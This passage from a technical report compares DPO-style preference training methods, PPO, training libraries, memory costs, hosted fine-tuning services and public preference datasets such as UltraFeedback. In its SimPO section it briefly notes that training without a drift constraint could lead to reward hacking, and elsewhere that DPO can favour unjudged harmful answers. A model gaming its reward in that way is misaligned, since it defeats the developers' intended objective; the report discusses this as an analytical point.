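In this formula, p(y) is the answer's probability per token (the geometric mean over its tokens), and λ is a small weight, between 0.1 and 0.25 in the main experiments. The method combines two training stages into one run. Each pair takes two passes through a model instead of four, because there is no reference model. A developer using DPO can already avoid most of that extra computation by computing the reference model's log-probabilities once and storing them, as Lambert suggests.

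Hong and colleagues reported that Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, won 72% of comparisons on the first version of AlpacaEval after ORPO, compared with 51% after fine-tuning and DPO. But their DPO runs may have been poor. The same DPO recipe applied to Llama 2 7B produced a model whose outputs they could not evaluate, although other teams have trained models of that size with DPO without such trouble.

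Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also drops the reference model, but keeps fine-tuning as a separate stage. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected that DPO rewards a gain over the reference model, which plays no part once the finished model generates text. After DPO training, only about half of the training pairs had a chosen answer with a higher average log-probability than the rejected one. SimPO compares those averages directly:

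$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer should lead. Dividing by length matters because every token lowers the total log-probability. A 100-token answer at −1 per token totals −100, while a 200-token answer at −0.9 per token totals −180, even though its tokens are more probable on average. Without the division, training had to inflate the probability of long answers to make them win, and the model produced long, repetitive text. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

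SimPO cut run time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation, though Meng and colleagues note that DPO could use as little memory if the reference model were run separately. SimPO's training objective has no explicit term to keep the model close to its starting point. It relies on a low learning rate and varied data to prevent drift, and Meng and colleagues accept that this could in principle lead to reward hacking.

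### The variants side by side

Each of these papers reports good results for its own method, but the papers use different models, data and tests. Meng and colleagues also ran the rival methods and tuned the settings of each. Their AlpacaEval 2 results are below, as length-corrected win rates in per cent. The "base" models had only the researchers' own supervised fine-tuning, and the "instruct" models had already been through their makers' post-training.

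| | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

IPO, KTO and ORPO all did worse than plain DPO in all four columns. Only SimPO did better, by 4 to 6 points, and its inventors ran the test. ORPO is meant to save a separate fine-tuning step, but here it did better when it started from a fine-tuned model than from a base model. The differences between methods are often smaller than the gain from using any of them, and a language model scored the chat answers used to compare them.

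*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, March 2026) is a more tightly controlled comparison. Li implemented 51 algorithms in one piece of software, so that runs of different DPO-style methods differ only in the loss. Li tested only some of them, comparing eight algorithms at up to four model sizes and, separately, DPO against 19 of its variants. The study took about 240 training runs and 235 hours of GPU time, and cost roughly $705.

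All the models came from the Qwen 2.5 family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The training prompts were the 7,473 practice problems in GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at those problems. The score was the share of the 1,319 test problems that a model answered correctly.

To compare the variants, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each loss, using a different random seed each time. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. With 19 comparisons, one may look good by luck, so Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. No variant beat DPO at the resulting threshold of 0.0026. ORPO came closest, with 53.9% and a p-value of 0.013. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring lower at 38.2%.

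Li concludes that the choice of loss changes scores by about one percentage point, but the data don't support so precise a figure. With five runs per method, DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and even ORPO's four-point lead was not statistically significant. The experiment could therefore have missed real gains of a few points.

A bug in the software also kept the random seed from reaching the component that shuffles the training data, and 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical losses on all five seeds. Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods, three times each. IPO then beat DPO in every run, by three points on average. The study is good evidence that no variant is much better than DPO on this task, but weaker evidence that all the methods perform equally well.

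SimPO's settings may explain its poor result. Meng and colleagues recommend a beta between 2 and 2.5, but Li used 0.1. With γ at 0.5 and a beta of 2.5, the chosen answer meets the margin when its average log-probability per token is 0.2 higher than the rejected answer's. With a beta of 0.1, it has to be 5 higher, which makes each token of the chosen answer, on average, about 150 times as probable as a token of the rejected one. Training would keep lowering the probability of rejected answers long after the model could distinguish them from chosen ones.

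Yet SimPO did best with those same settings on a larger model. The table shows Li's corrected results for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and the results for the one with 7 billion, in per cent. Li trained the larger model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adjusts a small set of added ones. The last column uses a looser rule for finding the answer in the model's text.

| | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion, looser rule |
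|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO rose from last place to first, while supervised fine-tuning fell from first to last. LoRA probably didn't cause this, since it scored nearly the same as full training at 3 billion parameters. Much of the reversal comes from formatting, because the strict scoring rule counts an answer only if it is written in the expected form, which SimPO's model did very reliably. Under the looser rule, DPO leads and SimPO falls to fourth. A small team that tests methods on a small model to save money could therefore choose the wrong one for the model it plans to release.

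The differences nearly vanished on other tests. Li took five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models, all trained on school problems, and tested them on harder competition problems. Their scores were within 0.54 points of one another, and within 0.47 points on general reasoning benchmarks.

Li's training data was all school mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. The pairs contained no human judgements about conduct, such as when to refuse a request or how to treat a distressed user, so the study cannot show whether one loss works better than another for training such behaviour. People also disagree about conduct far more than about arithmetic. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO handles contradictory labels better than DPO in the worst case, but problems with one right answer cannot test that.

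### DPO against well-tuned PPO

Soon after DPO appeared, models trained with it filled academic leaderboards, while ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) suspected that researchers had been comparing DPO with badly run PPO. They found that three changes greatly improved PPO: normalising the estimates of how much better or worse than expected each result was, using large batches, and slowly updating the reference model towards the trained model instead of freezing it.

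With those changes, PPO beat DPO in all of the experiments, which ranged from dialogue to programming. On CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of problems when it could generate a thousand programs and submit ten. AlphaCode, a specialised Google DeepMind system with 41 billion parameters, had solved 16.4%.

This result casts doubt on some earlier comparisons. Hong and colleagues found that ORPO beat PPO in 66% to 86% of comparisons, but they trained PPO against a reward model with only 350 million parameters. They attributed PPO's low scores to instability and reward mismatch. The three changes to PPO require expertise more than money, but small groups lacked that kind of expertise.

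In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the data. They trained models with both methods on a range of preference datasets, and also varied the reward models and prompts used for PPO. PPO did slightly better than DPO, but better preference data improved the models more than switching from DPO to PPO. A team with a limited budget would therefore gain more by improving its preference data than by switching to PPO, which takes more computing, time and engineering.

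### Why a fixed dataset can fall short

Xu and colleagues trace DPO's weakness to answers that the dataset doesn't contain. A small example shows the problem. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 45% each and C 10%. The dataset contains one comparison, in which A beat B. These two trained models have exactly the same DPO loss:

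| | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 |
| First trained model | 90% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 0.58 |
| Second trained model | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 1.82 |

Both models make A 100 times as probable as B, and the DPO loss depends only on that ratio. But the second model nearly always gives answer C, which nobody has judged. In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to whatever the model writes, so it would be three times as large for the second model as for the first. The second model would also write C often, and the reward model would score C each time.

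The reward model can be wrong about C too. In a synthetic test with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues found that both DPO and the learned reward model overrated answers missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO used the faulty reward model, but its KL penalty kept such answers rare. The researchers then trained language models on public data with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, choosing the safer answer unless both were safe. DPO did better after they narrowed the gap between the answers in the dataset and those the model writes.

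*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recounts a general result from Song and colleagues about coverage, meaning how well the data represents the answers a model might give. They proved that methods like DPO are guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data covers the answers of every policy that training might reach. Online methods need data covering only the best policy's answers, because they generate new answers during training, which provide information the original data lacks.

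A simpler reason is that a fixed dataset contains other models' mistakes. If the rejected answers contain errors that the model in training would never make, it learns little from lowering their probability, and its own habitual errors never appear in the data. Researchers call answers sampled from the model in training on-policy data, and answers from other models or older versions off-policy data. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes both on-policy sampling and lowering the probability of rejected answers as "mode-seeking", meaning they quickly move probability onto a few good answers instead of spreading it over all acceptable ones.

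### DPO on the model's own answers

DPO can also use on-policy data. In online DPO, the model writes two or more answers to each prompt during training, a judge (usually a reward model or another language model) picks the better one, and the model takes an ordinary DPO step on the new pair. Iterative DPO does this in rounds. The developer generates a whole dataset, trains the model on it, then generates another with the improved model. Another hybrid, HyPO, uses the fixed pairs for the DPO loss and fresh samples only to measure the KL penalty.

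All of these bring back part of what DPO had removed. Generating text is slow, and the judge is effectively a reward model. But in iterative DPO, generation, judging and training can run one after another on the same hardware, and the training step remains as simple as before. Meng and colleagues did a single round of this for their "instruct" models. Each model wrote five answers per prompt, and a small ranking model called PairRM selected the best and the worst. In their table, DPO with these pairs raised Llama 3 8B from 26.0% to 40.3%, with no new human labels.

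Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, tested when the extra work helps. They ran DPO for two rounds on three models. In each round they used either ready-made answers from a public dataset, UltraFeedback, or answers the model had just written. PairRM labelled both kinds, so the pairs differed in the source of the answers but not in how they were judged. The scores are again length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

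Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained heavily, started at 24.6%. Two rounds of training on ready-made answers raised it only to 27.8%, while two rounds on its own answers raised it to 44.5%. Zephyr 7B, which had been through only supervised fine-tuning, started at 8.1%. One round on ready-made answers raised it to 20.8%, but one round on its own answers raised it only to 13.7%. Its best result, 33.3%, came from training on ready-made answers and then on its own. Phi-2, the weakest of the three, did slightly better with ready-made answers throughout, but all its scores were between 4% and 6.5%, too close together to mean much.

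Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A model that has learned little about what people prefer needs varied examples, and its own answers are too similar and too poor to supply them. Once it has learned the basics, it gains more from high-quality answers close to what it already writes. They propose a test for which stage a model is in, and report that the pattern also holds for Qwen and Pythia models and for the SLiC-HF loss. The stages are a description fitted to results like these, and an AI judge produced all the scores. Still, the advice to start a weak model on a public dataset and then switch to its own answers is useful in practice.

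The source of the answers made a 17-point difference for Llama 3 after two rounds, while replacing the DPO loss with the best alternative added 4 to 6 points in Meng and colleagues' tests.

### What the cheap method gives up

For ordinary conversation, DPO seems to work nearly as well as the alternatives, provided that the data is good and at least some of it is on-policy. Lambert estimates that DPO's best results are slightly below those of reinforcement learning, which fits Ivison and colleagues' finding that data matters more than the algorithm. For a model that is already well trained, relying on a fixed public dataset is a larger handicap than using DPO.

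DPO falls further behind when a program can check whether the answer is right. In Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method similar to PPO but with no value function, solved 58.0% of the school math problems, and DPO solved 49.1%. The GRPO version used about eight times as much GPU time as DPO, but still less than three hours. Its advantage did not carry over to harder mathematics, as the two scored 26.6% and 26.5% on competition problems. Simply training the model to imitate correct solutions also beat DPO on the school problems at this size, and used less compute. Xu and colleagues' programming results, on much larger models, also favor online reinforcement learning over DPO.

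It is harder to say how much plain DPO loses on safety. Meng's benchmarks measure the quality of chat answers, and Li's measure whether a maths answer is correct. Ethayarajh and colleagues asked their judge about harmlessness, but only as part of a single verdict that also covered helpfulness and conciseness. Xu and colleagues did train on safety labels. Their finding that DPO can favour answers nobody has judged is more worrying for safety than for conversation, since one harmful answer may matter more than many dull ones.

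## What do the open software libraries do, and which costs do they cut?

Most of the work in a DPO training run lies outside the loss function. Someone has to format the text for the particular model, fit the model into memory and divide the job among several GPUs, the processors that do the calculation. Free libraries handle this work. The best known is TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. TRL and similar libraries cut engineering and hardware costs for both PPO and DPO, but users still have to choose the preference pairs.

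### What the user supplies

TRL's DPO trainer needs the name of a model and a dataset of preference pairs. This is a complete program, apart from the data:

```
from datasets import Dataset
from peft import LoraConfig
from trl import DPOConfig, DPOTrainer

pairs = Dataset.from_list([
    {"prompt": "...", "chosen": "...", "rejected": "..."},
])

DPOTrainer(
    model="name-of-an-open-model",
    args=DPOConfig(beta=0.1, learning_rate=1e-5),
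    train_dataset=pairs,
    peft_config=LoraConfig(),
).train()
```

The `args` and `peft_config` lines are optional, and `peft_config` switches on LoRA. By default, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, the trainer downloads the model, adds the markers that separate the speakers in a conversation, converts the text to tokens and computes the loss. If the user names no reference model, it uses the starting model. Beta defaults to 0.1 and the learning rate to one millionth, which were the main settings in the original DPO experiments. The `loss_type` option accepts 15 values, so a user can switch from DPO to IPO by changing one word.

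Some of the trainer's default settings can cause problems for beginners. It cuts off every example after 1,024 tokens, so long answers lose their endings. It also loads models in 32-bit precision, which doubles the memory needed for the weights compared with 16-bit.

During the run, the trainer logs how often the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, and the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers. The log-probabilities are worth watching because, as Hugging Face notes, DPO typically works by making rejected answers less likely rather than chosen ones more likely. In one public run, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, the average log-probability fell from −246 to −336 for chosen answers and from −251 to −404 for rejected ones.

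The software cannot check whether the chosen answer is better. If a user swapped the two columns by mistake, the program would still run normally, the loss would fall, and the model would learn to favour the worse answers.

### The memory arithmetic

Training a network takes far more memory than running it. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) counted 16 bytes for each parameter in training. Two bytes hold the weight in 16-bit precision and two hold its gradient. Adam, the usual optimizer, uses the other twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages based on its past gradients, at four bytes each. A frozen parameter needs only the two bytes for its weight. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this convention.

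A model with 7 billion parameters takes 112 GB of memory during training and 14 GB when frozen. PPO trains two of its four networks, the language model and the value function, and DPO trains one of its two.

| Set-up, 7 billion parameters | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, four networks | 224 GB | 28 GB | 252 GB |
| DPO, two networks | 112 GB | 14 GB | 126 GB |
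| DPO, reference log-probabilities stored in advance | 112 GB | none | 112 GB |
| DPO with LoRA | 0.2 GB | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| DPO with QLoRA | 0.2 GB | 5 GB | 5 GB |

DPO halves total memory only if all four PPO networks are the same size, and they were not for OpenAI's largest model. If the reward model and the value function had 1 billion parameters each, PPO would need 144 GB, only 14% more than DPO. GRPO has no value function, so it needs the same 126 GB as DPO when a program, rather than a reward model, checks the answers.

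Storing the reference model's log-probabilities saves only 11% of memory here, less than the half that Lambert estimates. It would save half only if the weights took up most of the memory and the optimizer very little.

All these totals leave out activations, the intermediate results a network keeps to compute gradients. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated that activations take 60 GB for a model of only 1.5 billion parameters reading 32 texts of about a thousand tokens each. Discarding most activations and recomputing them when needed cut that to about 8 GB but required a third more computation. TRL does this by default.

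Even without activations, 126 GB does not fit on an 80 GB A100, a common data-centre GPU. ZeRO, proposed by Rajbhandari and colleagues, divides the weights, gradients and optimizer state among the GPUs, and each GPU fetches the pieces it lacks when it needs them. With eight GPUs, the DPO run takes about 16 GB on each, but traffic between them rises by about 50%. Microsoft's DeepSpeed library includes ZeRO, and TRL can use it without changes to the training program.

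### How LoRA and QLoRA fit the job on one GPU

Most of the 126 GB is there because every weight is in training. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them all and trains a small addition to each weight matrix W:

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many as W. *LoRA* (2021) reports that on GPT-3 the method cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 but the memory needed by a factor of only three, since the frozen weights still have to be held in memory.

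LoRA also removes the need for a separate reference model. *BaLoRA* (2026), which describes a newer variant, explains that B usually starts at zero. The added part, called an adapter, therefore contributes nothing at first, and the model behaves exactly like its frozen base, which is the reference model in DPO. Using the same 14 GB of weights, the program computes an answer's log-probability once with the adapter on, for the model in training, and once with it off, for the reference.

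Switching off the adapter gives the correct reference model only if DPO starts from the bare base model. Many people first run supervised fine-tuning with an adapter and then continue training that adapter with DPO. Switching it off would then give the model from before the fine-tuning, so the software also has to keep a frozen copy of the adapter as it was when DPO began. That copy usually takes only tens of megabytes.

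*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) also compresses the frozen base model. It divides the weights into blocks of 64, scales each block by its largest value and replaces every weight with the nearest of 16 levels, which takes 4 bits to store. The levels are closer together near zero, where most weights are. Each block's scaling factor must also be stored, and compressing these factors saves another 0.37 bits per weight. The program expands the weights back to 16 bits for each calculation, and training changes only the adapter.

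On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the compressed base took 5.0 GB of memory and the adapter weights 26 MB, or about 0.2 GB with gradients and optimizer state. A training run needs more than this, mainly because of activations. The survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) gives a total of about 12 GB, which fits on a good gaming card. For a 65-billion-parameter model, Dettmers and colleagues reduced the requirement from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, so that it fitted on a single professional GPU.

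In these tests of supervised fine-tuning, there was no loss of quality compared with full 16-bit training, as long as every linear layer had an adapter. Putting adapters on only some of the attention layers, which was standard practice at the time, did not match full training on large models. These results are only indirect evidence about DPO. Li's comparison of LoRA with full training supports the same conclusion.

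The savings in the last two rows of the table therefore come more from LoRA and QLoRA than from DPO. PPO can use LoRA and QLoRA too. Its 252 GB falls to about 42 GB when the language model and the value function are trained with adapters and a single base serves as both language model and reference. QLoRA and DPO both came out in May 2023, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to what small teams could do afterwards.

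### OpenRLHF and cheaper PPO

LoRA does not speed up PPO's slow generation step. In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that generating the sample answers took about 80% of the time in PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Earlier open libraries put all four networks on the same GPUs, which left little memory for generation, so each GPU could generate only a few answers at a time.

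OpenRLHF puts the networks on different GPUs and coordinates them with Ray, a scheduling library. It generates answers with vLLM, a program built to serve language models to many users at once. vLLM divides its working memory into small pages to avoid waste, and starts a new answer as soon as another finishes. DeepSpeed then updates the weights, and OpenRLHF copies them to vLLM for the next round.

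Hu and colleagues compared their library with DeepSpeed-Chat, which they had tuned and partly debugged to make the test fair. The table shows how many seconds each took to process 1,024 prompts.

| Model size | GPUs | DeepSpeed-Chat | of which generation | OpenRLHF | of which generation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 16 | 855 | 590 | 471 | 263 | 1.8 |
| 13 billion | 32 | 1,529 | 1,147 | 609 | 372 | 2.5 |
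| 34 billion | 32 | 3,635 | 1,736 | 1,526 | 721 | 2.4 |
| 70 billion | 32 | 10,407 | 3,473 | 4,489 | 2,253 | 2.3 |

At these speeds, InstructGPT's PPO stage, with its 256,000 answers, would take 33 hours with OpenRLHF and 59 hours with DeepSpeed-Chat for a 7-billion-parameter model. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it would take 13 days with OpenRLHF and 30 days with DeepSpeed-Chat.

The 80% figure varies with the hardware, the software and, above all, the length of the answers. In these runs, generation took between 33% and 75% of DeepSpeed-Chat's time and between 47% and 61% of OpenRLHF's. For models that write out long chains of reasoning, the developers of vLLM put generation's share at up to 90%. DPO on a fixed dataset skips generation, so faster generation reduces DPO's advantage but doesn't remove it.

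OpenRLHF also lowered the hardware requirements. Hu and colleagues list PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s, gaming cards with 24 GB each. Their combined 96 GB is far less than the 252 GB that PPO would otherwise need, but the library can move the optimizer's 12 bytes per parameter to the computer's ordinary memory, which leaves 84 GB on the cards. A 70-billion-parameter model needed 16 A100s for PPO, and a 34-billion-parameter model needed 8 for DPO.

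The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with both methods. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model to the model before this training in 63.5% of comparisons, and the DPO model in 60.1%. With 160 prompts and a standard error of 3.8 points, that difference is too small to show which method did better.

Other libraries have since adopted similar designs. A later *OpenRLHF* paper reported speed-ups of 1.22 to 1.68 times over the best competing frameworks, a smaller lead than in 2024. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a review of 16 open reinforcement learning libraries, found that they had converged on running generation and training at the same time on separate groups of GPUs.

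### TRL and its competitors in 2026

Hugging Face released version 1.0 of its TRL library on 31 March 2026, more than six years after the first code. According to Hugging Face's announcement, *TRL v1.0* (2026), the library contained more than 75 post-training methods and had 3 million downloads a month. Two other popular tools build on TRL. Axolotl runs training from a configuration file, and Unsloth rewrites the most demanding calculations to make them faster. According to Hugging Face's documentation, Unsloth cuts training time by up to half and memory use by up to 70%.

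Most of the 75 methods are experimental, and Hugging Face may change them at any time. It promises stability for a short list that includes supervised fine-tuning, reward models, DPO and two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and RLOO. A method joins the list if enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. ORPO was still experimental at the release, and Hugging Face did not name PPO among the stable methods.

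The announcement also compared TRL with eight other tools, including veRL, which is built for reinforcement learning on very large models; LLaMA-Factory, which offers simple fine-tuning of many models; and Tinker, a hosted service from the company Thinking Machines.

| | TRL | OpenRLHF | veRL | LLaMA-Factory | Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | DPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO, IPO and others | DPO only | none | DPO, KTO and ORPO, through TRL | building blocks only |
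| Reinforcement learning | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ | the same four and others | PPO, through TRL | building blocks only |
| Effort to set up | low | high | very high | low | low |
| Downloads per month | 3.0 million | 3,600 | 101,600 | 25,600 | 363,300 |
| GitHub stars | 17,800 | 9,200 | 20,200 | 69,000 | 3,000 |

This is TRL's own comparison, and some entries are open to dispute. Hu and colleagues listed KTO among OpenRLHF's methods in 2024. Thinking Machines' documentation for Tinker includes the tutorial *DPO and Preference Learning*, and the company's *Learning from Preferences* describes ready-made recipes for DPO and three-stage RLHF. Hu and colleagues had also published their own table, in which OpenRLHF had every listed feature and TRL lacked about half. There is less dispute that TRL is easy to start with and covers the most methods, and that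 OpenRLHF and veRL suit large reinforcement learning runs.

TRL's download count is a poor measure of how many people use it, because a server that reinstalls TRL for every job adds to the count each time, and so does anyone who installs a tool that depends on it. LLaMA-Factory has nearly four times as many stars (bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub) as TRL, but less than 1% as many downloads. We can tell from these figures that TRL is a standard component, but we can't use them to estimate how many people train models with it, let alone how many use DPO.

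### Preference training as a service

Some companies run the whole training job for a fee. The customer uploads preference pairs, chooses a model and perhaps a value for beta, and gets a trained model back. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for the university's researchers, recommends using one's own cluster for sensitive data. It lists minimal set-up and pay-as-you-go pricing as the advantages of a hosted service.

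Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, added DPO and training from a web browser in April 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Together AI enhancements make AI fine-tuning faster and easier* (2025). CMOtech reported that at launch, LoRA on models of up to 16 billion parameters cost $0.48 per million tokens, and DPO cost 2.5 times that. One DPO pass over a dataset of 10 million tokens would therefore have cost about $12. Together AI still offered DPO in May 2026, with no minimum charge, according to its *Pricing* page.

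Tinker gives its customers more control, because they write the training loop in Python on their own computers while each call in the loop runs on Thinking Machines' cluster. InfoQ (2025) described Tinker at launch as using LoRA throughout and supporting models as large as Qwen-235B, which few small groups could train on their own hardware.

The large cloud companies offer preference training too. In December 2025, AWS's *New serverless model customization capability in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025) introduced DPO for Amazon's own Nova models and several open-weight families. Amazon added an NVIDIA model the following June, but AWS's *SageMaker AI now supports serverless fine-tuning for NVIDIA Nemotron models* (2026) mentioned only supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning. Google still documented preference tuning for Gemini in August 2026. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini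 models* limits it to text and small adapters, and strongly recommends supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers first.

OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning. It closed the service to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, published a guide to training them with DPO in February 2026. But its schedule from that June listed an October retirement for the GPT-4.1 family, for which it had introduced DPO a year earlier.

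OpenAI's service included a safeguard that TRL's DPO trainer lacks. According to OpenAI's guide to DPO, the company tests each newly trained model in 13 safety categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If the model fails too often in any category, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. OpenAI can do this because the model never leaves its servers. With TRL and an open-weight model, the person who trained the model decides whether to run any such test.

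## Where does the preference data come from, and what does it teach?

Training software accepts any pairs in the right format, so what a model learns from DPO depends on who compared the answers and what they were looking for. Few small teams pay for their own comparisons. Most download a public dataset. In the best known one, UltraFeedback, GPT-4, not people, judged the answers on qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, but not on safety. Some public data does compare answers for safety, but much of it has serious flaws or limits on its use.

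### From paid comparisons to AI labels

The early public data came from people. Anthropic collected its helpful and harmless comparisons separately. For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked a model for advice and picked the better of two replies. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke a bad reply and marked the more harmful of the two, which left the other as the chosen answer. According to Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Developers have since trained more than 200 models on this data, and so largely on the intuitions of that small group.

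*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compares its dataset with the main public sets of human comparisons. OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open chat assistant.

| Dataset | Pairs | Labelled by | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpful part | 118,263 | people | 95 |
| OpenAI, summaries | 92,858 | people | 37 |
| OpenAI, answers based on web searches | 19,578 | people | 188 |
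| OpenAssistant | 17,966 | people | 221 |
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | GPT-4 | 305 |

New human data is expensive. In *Preference Data*, a 2026 chapter of his textbook, Lambert puts a "smaller" contract with a data vendor at about $500,000 for weekly deliveries over six weeks. He calls a contract of this size typical in a lecture, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*. Buyers often discard much of the first batches while working out with the vendor what they want. Vendors also can't meet all the demand, and they favour customers with large budgets or famous names.

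Lambert does not state a price per comparison for the contract, but annotators' wages give a rough lower limit. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators for its safety dataset at Peking University earned an average of $8 to $9 an hour. Assuming ten careful comparisons an hour, each would cost 80 to 90 cents in wages, before recruitment, quality checks or a vendor's margin.

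An AI label costs a few cents. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the GPT-4o scores used to train Tülu 3, a family of openly trained models from the Allen Institute for AI, cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or less than 4 cents for each prompt and all its answers. At that rate, Lambert's $500,000 would pay for labels on more than 13 million prompts.

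Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early use of AI feedback, replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a language model's, but people still compared answers for helpfulness. UltraFeedback, which brought AI feedback to open chat models on a large scale, used a model to judge helpfulness and did not collect judgements of harmlessness.

### UltraFeedback, step by step

Cui and colleagues started with 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. The datasets included conversations that users had shared, ordinary language tasks, and questions that test whether models repeat popular falsehoods.

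They then assembled 17 models, ranging from GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's Bard to small open ones such as Alpaca 7B, and drew four at random to answer each prompt. They included strong and weak models from the same families so that a family's writing style would not always go with good answers. They also gave each model a short principle to follow, such as honesty, which made the answers more varied.

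GPT-4 read the four answers to a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (expressing doubt where the answering model lacks the knowledge) and helpfulness. It had a written standard for every score and had to explain its reasons. Scoring about 256,000 answers this way produced more than a million scores.

DPO needs pairs, not scores. The usual conversion, as Lambert describes it, makes the highest-rated answer the chosen one and picks the rejected one at random from the rest. Suppose GPT-4 gave these scores to four answers, and the developer ranks them by their averages:

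| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Answer A becomes the chosen answer, and the rejected answer is drawn uniformly at random from B, C and D. If B is drawn, training pushes the model away from the more truthful answer. The pair no longer includes the scores, so the DPO loss also treats A against B exactly like A against D. Hugging Face trained its Zephyr model on a version of UltraFeedback with one such pair per prompt, and many others have used that version since.

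To see whether people would agree with GPT-4, Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs, 100 of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from three chat benchmarks. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, about as often as the students agreed with one another (55% to 58%). Ties were allowed, so random guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 was less reliable than the students on mathematics, code and logic, where their verdicts were closer to those of an expert who had worked out the right answers.

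The data does not cover harmlessness. Cui and colleagues say they did not deliberately include safety conversations, and warn that models trained on the data could still behave badly if provoked.

*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study, re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three other scorers. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the dataset's choice 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. The third, which scores only safety, agreed 45.2% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The study interprets this as a sign that the labels trade safety for helpfulness. But the low agreement may only reflect that most of the prompts probably raise no safety question, which would leave the safety scorer little basis for choosing. Under either interpretation, there is no reason to expect these pairs to teach a model when to refuse.

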